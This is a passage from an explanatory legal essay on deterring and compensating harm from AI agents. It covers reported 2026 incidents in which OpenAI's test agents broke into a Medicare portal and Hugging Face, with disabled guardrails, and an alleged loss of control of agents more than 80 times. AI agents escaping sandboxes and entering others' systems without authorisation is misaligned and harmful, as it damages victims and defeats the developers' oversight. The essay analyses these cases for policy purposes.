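Police can also make crime less profitable, which is the other side of Becker's comparison. The United States prosecutes only a tiny fraction of hackers, but in 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to stop suspicious transfers handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million (58%) of it, according to Security Point Break. Freezing payments would not help against an agent that broke into a statistics portal looking for figures.

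### Making careful firms more careful

The people in those studies are unlike OpenAI's research staff. A booter's customer decides to attack somebody, and the threat of punishment may change that decision. At an AI company, the important decisions come earlier and look harmless, such as whether to give an agent open internet access, how many people should read the alerts, and whether a test can start before someone has checked the network. A penalty can work there only by making precautions seem worth taking.

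Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor discuss "hard AI crimes" in *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024). These are cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person and no human is to blame. They argue that lawyers should worry less about whom to blame for these crimes and more about how to deter them. They also consider whether penalties could deter an AI agent, since an agent that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of an action could count a legal penalty as a drawback.

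Focusing on deterrence instead of blame is useful because a legislature can ask which rule would have prevented the Medicare breach without first deciding who was at fault. Deterring the agent directly is much less promising. A fine can deter software only if its developers have trained it to treat a fine as a cost, so the law would still have to persuade the developers. An agent trained to put the cost of an illegal break-in at A$13,500 would also break in whenever the information was worth more than that. Developers would do better to train it to treat other people's computers as off limits, however valuable the information.

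A precaution saves the company money if it costs less than the incidents it prevents would. The company in the earlier example, which starts a billion agent runs, can expect about ten break-ins and, at A$13,500 each, A$135,000 in fines. A monitoring system that prevented nine of the ten would save about A$121,500 in fines, less than a good engineer's salary for a year. If criminal fines were the only consequence, the company would have little reason to build the system.

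An AI company can lose far more money through lost customers, lost government contracts and civil lawsuits than through fines under the Crimes Act. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to apologise even though the likely criminal fine was trivial, so it was evidently worried about something other than the fine.

Harsher penalties may also deter firms more than hackers, because a company has lawyers who read sentencing guidelines and can tell the board what a new maximum fine would mean, while a teenager renting a booter does not read them. But research offers only limited support for relying on fines alone. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the existing studies of corporate offending and found mixed results for single measures, including punishment. Agencies did best when they used several measures together, such as inspections, penalties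 and advice.

The most convincing study of what makes firms take more care concerns accidents at work. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the improvement had reduced jobs or sales. The comparison with AI companies is fair because employers do not intend to injure their staff, just as OpenAI did not intend to enter the Medicare portal. However, a regulator knows far more about guarding a saw than about containing an AI agent.

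A random inspection does not require an accident or a report of one. An inspector who visited OpenAI in June might have asked why agents in a sealed test were reaching the internet, without needing to prove what anyone intended.

Threatening individual staff with punishment is harder to do well. Krook describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no one person seems responsible. One employee may have written the agent's instructions, another reduced the safeguards and a third misread the alert. Imprisoning any one of them would seem arbitrary and might lead colleagues to avoid the safety team. If the organisation is penalised instead, its managers can decide who could have prevented the harm most easily, which they usually know better than a prosecutor.

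Too large a penalty might lead a small developer to abandon a useful product, or a large company to stop running the risky tests that reveal what its models can do. These objections apply mainly to strict liability with very high fines, and less to a rule that excuses companies that took reasonable precautions.

### Liability and disclosure

The public knows about most of the 2026 incidents because companies reported them. Even Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion into its own systems, could not say whose agents were responsible until OpenAI checked its records. A law that punished companies for what they disclosed could leave victims knowing much less.

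Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that heavier fines can lead a company to monitor its staff less if the law makes it liable for every crime regardless of its efforts. Monitoring prevents some crimes but uncovers others, which increases the company's chance of punishment. The argument applies even more strongly to AI agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs, but a company afraid of prosecution could choose not to search, or could delete its logs after a month.

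A company's incentive to hide a breach depends on how likely it is to be found out. Suppose the chance is 5%, the fine for the breach is A$990,000, and hiding it carries an extra fine. A company that reports pays A$990,000, while one that stays silent has a 5% chance of paying both fines. A company guided by money alone will report only if the extra fine is more than 19 times the fine for the breach, or about A$18.8 million.

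A discount for reporting makes this much easier. If companies that come forward pay only a tenth of the fine, they pay A$99,000, and the fine for concealment need only exceed A$990,000. If a prompt report brings complete immunity, almost any penalty for concealment is enough. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a government can charge self-reporters slightly less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent, with little loss of deterrence. The weakness is that a 5% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty for silence small, so the discounted fine has to be small too unless the chance of discovery rises.

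American aviation has used immunity of this sort since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for inadvertent violations, but not for crimes or accidents. A company that lost control of an agent without causing serious harm is in much the same position as a pilot who strayed into the wrong airspace. The comparison is imperfect because radar may have recorded the pilot's error anyway, while an AI company may hold the only record of what its agent did.

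Concealing a break-in is also easier to prosecute than the break-in itself, because hiding something requires a person to decide to hide it. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million users and drivers of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Joe Sullivan, its security chief, arranged for the company to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements stating that they had taken no data. At the time, a federal regulator was investigating Uber's security. A jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Prosecutors could prove what he knew from what he did and signed. Nobody has found that kind of evidence about the Medicare breach itself.

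Voluntary reporting is unfair because companies that report attacks take the blame, while those that keep quiet look safe. A duty to report would reduce this unfairness, and there is some evidence that such duties also reduce harm. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data. Identity theft resulting from breaches fell by 6.1% on average. Customers who know about a breach can change their passwords, and companies that expect embarrassment have a reason to improve their security. The UK Home Office's *Ransomware Consultation Options Assessment* (2025) includes mandatory reporting of ransomware incidents for specific sectors among its options.

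OpenAI's behaviour suggests that moderate legal pressure does not stop a large company from disclosing incidents. Less than two weeks after Albanese raised possible offences, the company had also disclosed the national parks incident. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one company under intense scrutiny, which may have expected journalists or researchers to find the incident anyway.

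A mandatory duty works only if a company knows what its agents have done and someone outside can check. To ensure both, a legislature would have to require companies to keep their logs for a fixed period, search them, and let an auditor test a sample. Large laboratories could do this, but it would be difficult to impose on a freelancer running one agent on a home computer.

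## Civil suits and regulators as a route across borders

Someone harmed by an AI agent can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and a regulator can act against a company without accusing it of a crime. Neither route requires an arrest. Even if a foreign defendant ignores a civil claim, the court can usually decide the case once it finds that it has jurisdiction and that the claimant delivered the papers properly.

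A claimant also has less to prove than a prosecutor. Negligence is often enough, and for that the claimant must show, on the lower civil standard of proof, that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused it damage. If Services Australia sued OpenAI over the Medicare portal, it would not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in or knew about one. The court would ask whether a careful company would have let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the open internet, and whether OpenAI should have noticed the intrusion sooner. Some laws impose strict liability, under which even a careful defendant has to pay.

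Civil claims are often weakest on damage. The Medicare agent read some program files and left a test file, so Services Australia's loss is probably the cost of investigating. English and Australian courts rarely allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property. The American CFAA lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if it reaches $5,000. However, they have to prove the same state of mind as a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software.

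### Two California suits over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's main hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to enter computer systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and is not asking for damages. Hugging Face did not join the case.

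Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under the hacking statute. LASST is neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over any unlawful or unfair business practice. Private claimants have to show that the practice cost them money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association could sue over this kind of loss, as long as the spending was not part of preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably dispute that LASST's spending counts as such a loss, because a legal group that works on AI safety might have spent the money anyway.

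The other difficulty is proving fault, since the hacking statute covers people who "knowingly" gain access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to the company's decision to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and set them tasks they could not solve as intended. The public facts look more like confusion than willful blindness, but if the case survives the early stages, LASST can demand internal messages and question staff under oath. It has also argued that making outsiders bear the cost of unsafe testing is an unfair practice in itself, which depends less on what anyone knew. OpenAI told CNBC that the suit is "completely without merit".

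California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued in the same court, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction (an order to stop the harm), disgorgement (the surrender of profits from wrongdoing) and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

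The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that a swarm of them once gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as saying that the subpoenas produced "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted letters. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

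The size of the fine depends on how the court counts violations. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. But the state also alleges deception, and a court can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI meant them to.

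The nuisance claim is more experimental. California law defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and the typical examples are foul air and blocked roads. In 2017 an appeals court extended the idea to three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and in 2019 they agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers. Bonta will have to persuade the court that unsafe testing in one company's systems threatens the public, and a long list of unrelated victims should help him more than the Hugging Face attack alone.

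OpenAI has responded publicly that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Being singled out is no defence to a claim of deception. The response might even help show that the harm was foreseeable, since a careful company plans for a danger the whole industry recognises. Four other non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, treat the problem as industry-wide. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies alongside OpenAI, and cites the Australian breach among its examples.

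Neither the LASST case nor the state case had a publicly reported ruling by early December. OpenAI will probably first file a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss a case because it would fail even if every allegation were true. LASST's suit is more vulnerable to a demurrer than the state's, because the attorney general does not have to show any loss of his own.

### The law against blaming the AI

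LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which was passed as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section.

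Courts often hold that one person's free choice to commit a crime breaks the chain of causation from someone else's earlier carelessness. Section 1714.46 stops a company from making the same argument about its agent's unexpected decision to hack. The company can still dispute causation on other grounds, say that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person. In a Californian case over Irregular's hacking exercise, Irregular and OpenAI could blame each other but not the model.

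The section therefore does not make anyone liable. It stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents, not the company, broke into Hugging Face, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI acted "knowingly". It would be more useful to a victim suing in negligence, where knowledge is not required and a company might otherwise argue that its agent's choices were an independent cause. A foreign victim could rely on the section only if the court applied Californian law.

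### Suing in the deployer's home court

Any victim, foreign or not, can sue OpenAI in California, because the company has its headquarters there. The court could enforce its judgment directly against the company's money and property. American procedure would also let the victim demand the agent's logs and the staff's messages, which Australian police could get only through a formal request between governments. Californian hacking law allows the owner of a computer to claim legal fees and the cost of checking it for damage, but only if they prove the access was knowing. In an ordinary negligence claim each side pays its own lawyers, so a clinic that lost €60,000 could easily spend more than that to win.

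The judge might also decline to hear the case under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, which lets a court pause or dismiss a claim that another country's courts are better suited to hear. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Norwegian and Swedish patients' families sued a Californian company over heart valves it had made in California. The state's Supreme Court upheld a decision to pause the cases so that Scandinavian courts could hear them, even though much of the evidence was in California. The manufacturer had promised to accept those courts' jurisdiction and pay their judgments.

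An Australian claim over the portal would have a better chance of staying in California, because nearly all the disputed conduct, witnesses and logs are there, while the evidence in Australia mainly concerns one server. If the judge sent the case away, the victim would want a promise like the valve maker's, which would solve the problem of enforcing a judgment abroad.

### Suing at home and collecting abroad

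A victim who sues at home has a familiar and probably sympathetic court, but must still find assets to collect from. Recovery depends on whether the local court can hear the case, which country's law it will apply, and whether a court where the defendant has assets will enforce the judgment.

#### Forum and applicable law in the EU

Within the EU, the Brussels I Regulation determines which country's courts can hear a case. A claimant can sue a defendant in the country where the defendant is domiciled. If the wrong is not a breach of contract, the claimant can also sue in the place "where the harmful event occurred". In a 1976 case about a French mine that polluted the Rhine and damaged Dutch nurseries, the EU's highest court held that this covers both the place of the act and the place of the damage. If a programmer in Madrid ran an agent that damaged a French clinic's server, the clinic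 could sue in Spain or in France, and a French judgment would be enforceable in Spain without further court approval.

For defendants from outside the EU, Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens and companies sue almost any foreigner in French courts. The clinic could therefore sue the Canadian programmer in France and enforce a judgment anywhere in the EU where the programmer had property.

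The Rome II Regulation then decides which law applies. This is generally the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the act took place or where its indirect consequences are felt. French law would govern a claim for damage to a server in Lyon even if the agent was started in Toronto. If the clinic's records were on a rented server in Dublin, Irish law might apply instead, because EU courts generally treat a victim's financial loss at home as an indirect consequence. Rome II excludes claims for violation of privacy, so patients whose records an agent copied would have to rely on data protection law and national rules.

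#### English law

Britain kept the main rules of Rome II after it left the EU, so English law would usually govern a claim about damage in England. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on AI for consultation. The taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable. Nor can a deployer be vicariously liable for it, as an employer is for an employee, because vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by a person. The victim has to sue the people or companies behind the system, normally in negligence.

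The statement does not bind judges, though they would probably take it seriously. Its reasoning also suggests that England has less need for a special rule like California's, because a defendant who says "the AI did it" has not identified another person who could be responsible. The harm must still be foreseeable, but English courts ask only whether someone could have foreseen harm of that kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a deployer who could foresee that an agent might damage other people's systems should not escape liability because the agent found an unusual way in.

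The restriction on claims for purely financial loss is a much larger obstacle in English law. A patient who is injured because an agent corrupted a hospital's files has an ordinary claim, but a company whose price list was copied by an agent will struggle to recover anything in negligence.

#### Getting the judgment honoured

California has adopted a uniform American law under which its courts normally recognise foreign judgments for a sum of money. The foreign court must have had jurisdiction by standards that Californian judges accept and treated the defendant fairly. OpenAI would find it hard to avoid an Australian judgment if it had taken part in the case, or if the claim arose from business it did through an office in Australia. If it had stayed away and its only link to Australia was that the agent accessed a server there, recognition would be much less certain.

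Canadian courts are unusually open to foreign judgments. In *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003), an Ontario couple had sold a vacant lot in Florida for $8,000 and failed to defend a Florida lawsuit over the sale. The Supreme Court of Canada enforced the Florida judgment, which had grown to roughly C$800,000 with interest, because the dispute had a real and substantial connection with Florida. An Ontario court could apply the same reasoning to order the freelance programmer to pay a French judgment, since the clinic and the damage were in France. That is a more realistic threat to the programmer than extradition.

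English courts are stricter. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), Texan workers failed to collect damages for asbestos injuries from a British company. Since that decision, an American judgment is normally unenforceable in England unless the defendant was present in the United States or submitted to the American court. A British deployer that never went to Ohio could ignore a lawsuit there with little risk to its property in England.

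The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 should make enforcement more predictable, and it now binds the EU and Britain. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, so it does not help a European victim enforce a judgment against an American company in the United States. Even between members, it is poorly suited to harm from AI agents. It requires a court to enforce a foreign judgment only if the case has one of several listed connections with the country that gave the judgment. For wrongs outside a contract, the listed connection covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have taken place in that country.

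A judgment for stolen or corrupted data fails the first part of that test. A judgment for physical harm may fail the second, because a British deployer could argue that it acted in Britain, even if its agent shut down a machine in Germany. The Convention also excludes privacy disputes and lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. Other connections are more useful, such as the defendant habitually residing in the country that gave the judgment, or arguing the case there without objecting to jurisdiction. National law can still allow enforcement where the Convention does not.

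A victim who sues at home can also get evidence from the United States. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, an American district court can order a person or company in its district to hand over documents for use in a foreign case. The claimant applies directly to the court, without going through either government. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, but an Australian claimant could use the statute to ask for the Medicare agent's logs and would probably wait much less than ten months.

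### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving negligence. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised one expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

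The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges can take its ability to learn after release into account. They can also order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect, the causal link or both, subject to some conditions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also lets the claimant sue the EU importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so the claimant may not have to collect abroad.

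Suppose an agent sold to consumers strays from its task and wipes the family photographs on a stranger's computer in Munich. The stranger could claim for the lost data without having bought the product. But only individuals can claim, and the Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It doesn't cover a company's business records or data that an agent merely copied.

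The French clinic therefore has no claim under the Directive, though a patient whose treatment went wrong might. The Directive also would not have covered the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents, because the victims were organisations and OpenAI was running models it had not put on the market.

### The AI Act inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Regulators can act without a victim suing. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, roughly a thousand times the A$990,000 fine for unauthorised modification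 under Australian law.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests covered three topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations in the EU.

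The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for "research, testing or development" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption puts both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. At first reading, it fits the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI was measuring the abilities of experimental models inside its own systems.

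The Commission has two fairly good replies. First, Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, and that word would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the Act defines that narrowly as trying out a system for its intended purpose. The second reply works better for the agent that OpenAI sent onto the live internet to research medicine spending than for a hacking test that was supposed to stay sealed. But that agent's target was in Australia, so the Commission would need another EU link, such as the damage to the German developers' wiki.

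By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests the Commission intends to rely on Article 55. Either company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, and a ruling might take years.

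### Clearview AI and the problem of collecting a fine

A regulator outside the United States can fine an American company much more easily than it can collect the money. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of photos of faces from the internet to build a search tool for police. Five European data protection authorities fined it for breaking privacy law.

| Authority | Fine | Decided | Afterwards |
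|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | Early 2022 | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | About £7.5 million | May 2022 | Still in dispute before the tribunals after a 2025 ruling |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | No reported payment |
| France | €20 million | October 2022 | €5.2 million more in 2023, for ignoring the regulator's order |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 | Clearview filed no objection, so lost its right to appeal |

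The fines total more than €100 million. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said that Clearview had ignored the EU fines, and no authority has announced a payment. Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so the authorities have no obvious assets to seize. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. noyb went further and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might risk arrest if they travelled to Europe.

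Clearview did contest the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal overturned it, reasoning that Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose work was outside the scope of British data protection law. The information commissioner appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the law did apply, because Clearview's processing related to its customers' monitoring of people in Britain. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the remaining grounds of appeal. The ruling strengthens the commissioner's jurisdiction to prescribe, but it does not enable anyone to collect the fine from a bank account in New York.

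To enforce a fine in the United States, a foreign regulator would need an American court, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penal laws. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court limited that rule to laws that punish an offence against the public, not laws that compensate a private person. The uniform law on foreign judgments, which California has adopted, also excludes fines, penalties and taxes. English courts follow a similar rule.

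A court that collected a fine for a foreign government would be using its own officers to carry out that government's policy. It would also have to decide which governments deserved such help, and judges prefer to leave that choice to treaties. Few treaties cover regulatory fines, and the Hague Judgments Convention excludes administrative matters. The rule against collecting foreign fines protects people as well as companies. Without it, an authoritarian government could fine an exile for criticising the regime and ask a court in London to collect.

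A court may enforce a foreign award of private compensation where it would not enforce a foreign fine. A French court ordered a Californian art dealer to pay €2 million for breaking an order about copyright in photographs of Picasso's work. The dealer argued that this was a penalty, but in *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) a US federal appeals court held that the award was enforceable in California in principle, because its purpose was to compensate the copyright owner and not to punish a public wrong. An Australian victim who won damages would therefore be in a much better position to collect than an Australian regulator that imposed a fine of the same amount.

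Plaintiffs in the United States have also done better against Clearview than the European authorities have. They sued mainly under an Illinois law on biometric data, and a federal judge in Chicago approved their class settlement in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave the class the value of a 23% stake in the company, which the lawyers put at about $52 million.

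OpenAI is American, like Clearview, but it sells subscriptions across Europe and has an Irish subsidiary, so a European authority could seize payments from local customers or restrict its sales. When Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, the company challenged the decision in court. A small developer with no business in Europe could ignore such a decision, as Clearview did, and so could the Canadian freelancer.

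### Pooled compensation

Many victims will have no defendant worth suing, because nobody can identify the operator or because the operator has no money. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics looks for a remedy in industries that already deal with harm across borders, examining compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran draws from them several principles that might suit AI: strict liability, compensation funds, sharing of risk between companies, and channelling, which means directing every claim to one party. Tran does not design an institution, because agreement between governments is so unlikely at present.

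The nuclear conventions of the 1960s show how the principles work together. If a reactor accident harms people in several member countries, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims cannot sue the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. The operator's liability can be capped, but the operator must carry insurance to cover it. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and other members enforce the judgments. The United States has its own scheme, in which every reactor operator must also contribute to a common pool if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance pays.

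An equivalent for AI agents would remove most of the obstacles in this section. The French clinic would not have to prove carelessness, choose between the programmer and the model's developer, or wonder whether a foreign court would honour its judgment. But nuclear plants are few, licensed and impossible to hide, whereas anyone can run an agent. A requirement to buy insurance could hardly be enforced against a freelancer with a home computer, let alone a criminal. If the law channelled claims to the developer instead, the number of defendants would be manageable, but developers would pay for deployers' carelessness, and Irregular would have had less reason to check its network connection.

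Insurers also need to estimate losses. Tran uses a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by complexity and response time. Private insurance works best for simple risks that can be dealt with quickly, where the victims and losses are easy to identify. Many agent intrusions are of that type, and Tran notes that major insurers are already trying out policies for chatbot errors. Private insurance would cope less well with a swarm of agents that disabled hospitals in six countries. Tran thinks such events would need governments to act together, and doubts whether taxpayers should back a private technology that may not serve the public as vaccines do.

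Politics can also keep countries out of international liability schemes. The Soviet Union belonged to neither international convention on nuclear liability when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers in Western Europe whose produce the fallout contaminated. A country that thinks it is in an AI race has a similar reason to stay out of a scheme that would make its companies pay foreigners.

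A narrower version seems more practical. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A single country, or the EU, could require the large AI companies that sell there to fund something similar for local victims of agents whose operators cannot be found or cannot pay. This would not need a treaty, because the companies already have customers and income there. The levy would have to rise for companies whose models caused more claims, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Someone would also have to work out which company's model an unidentified agent had used, which might be impossible if an attacker ran an altered open model on rented servers.
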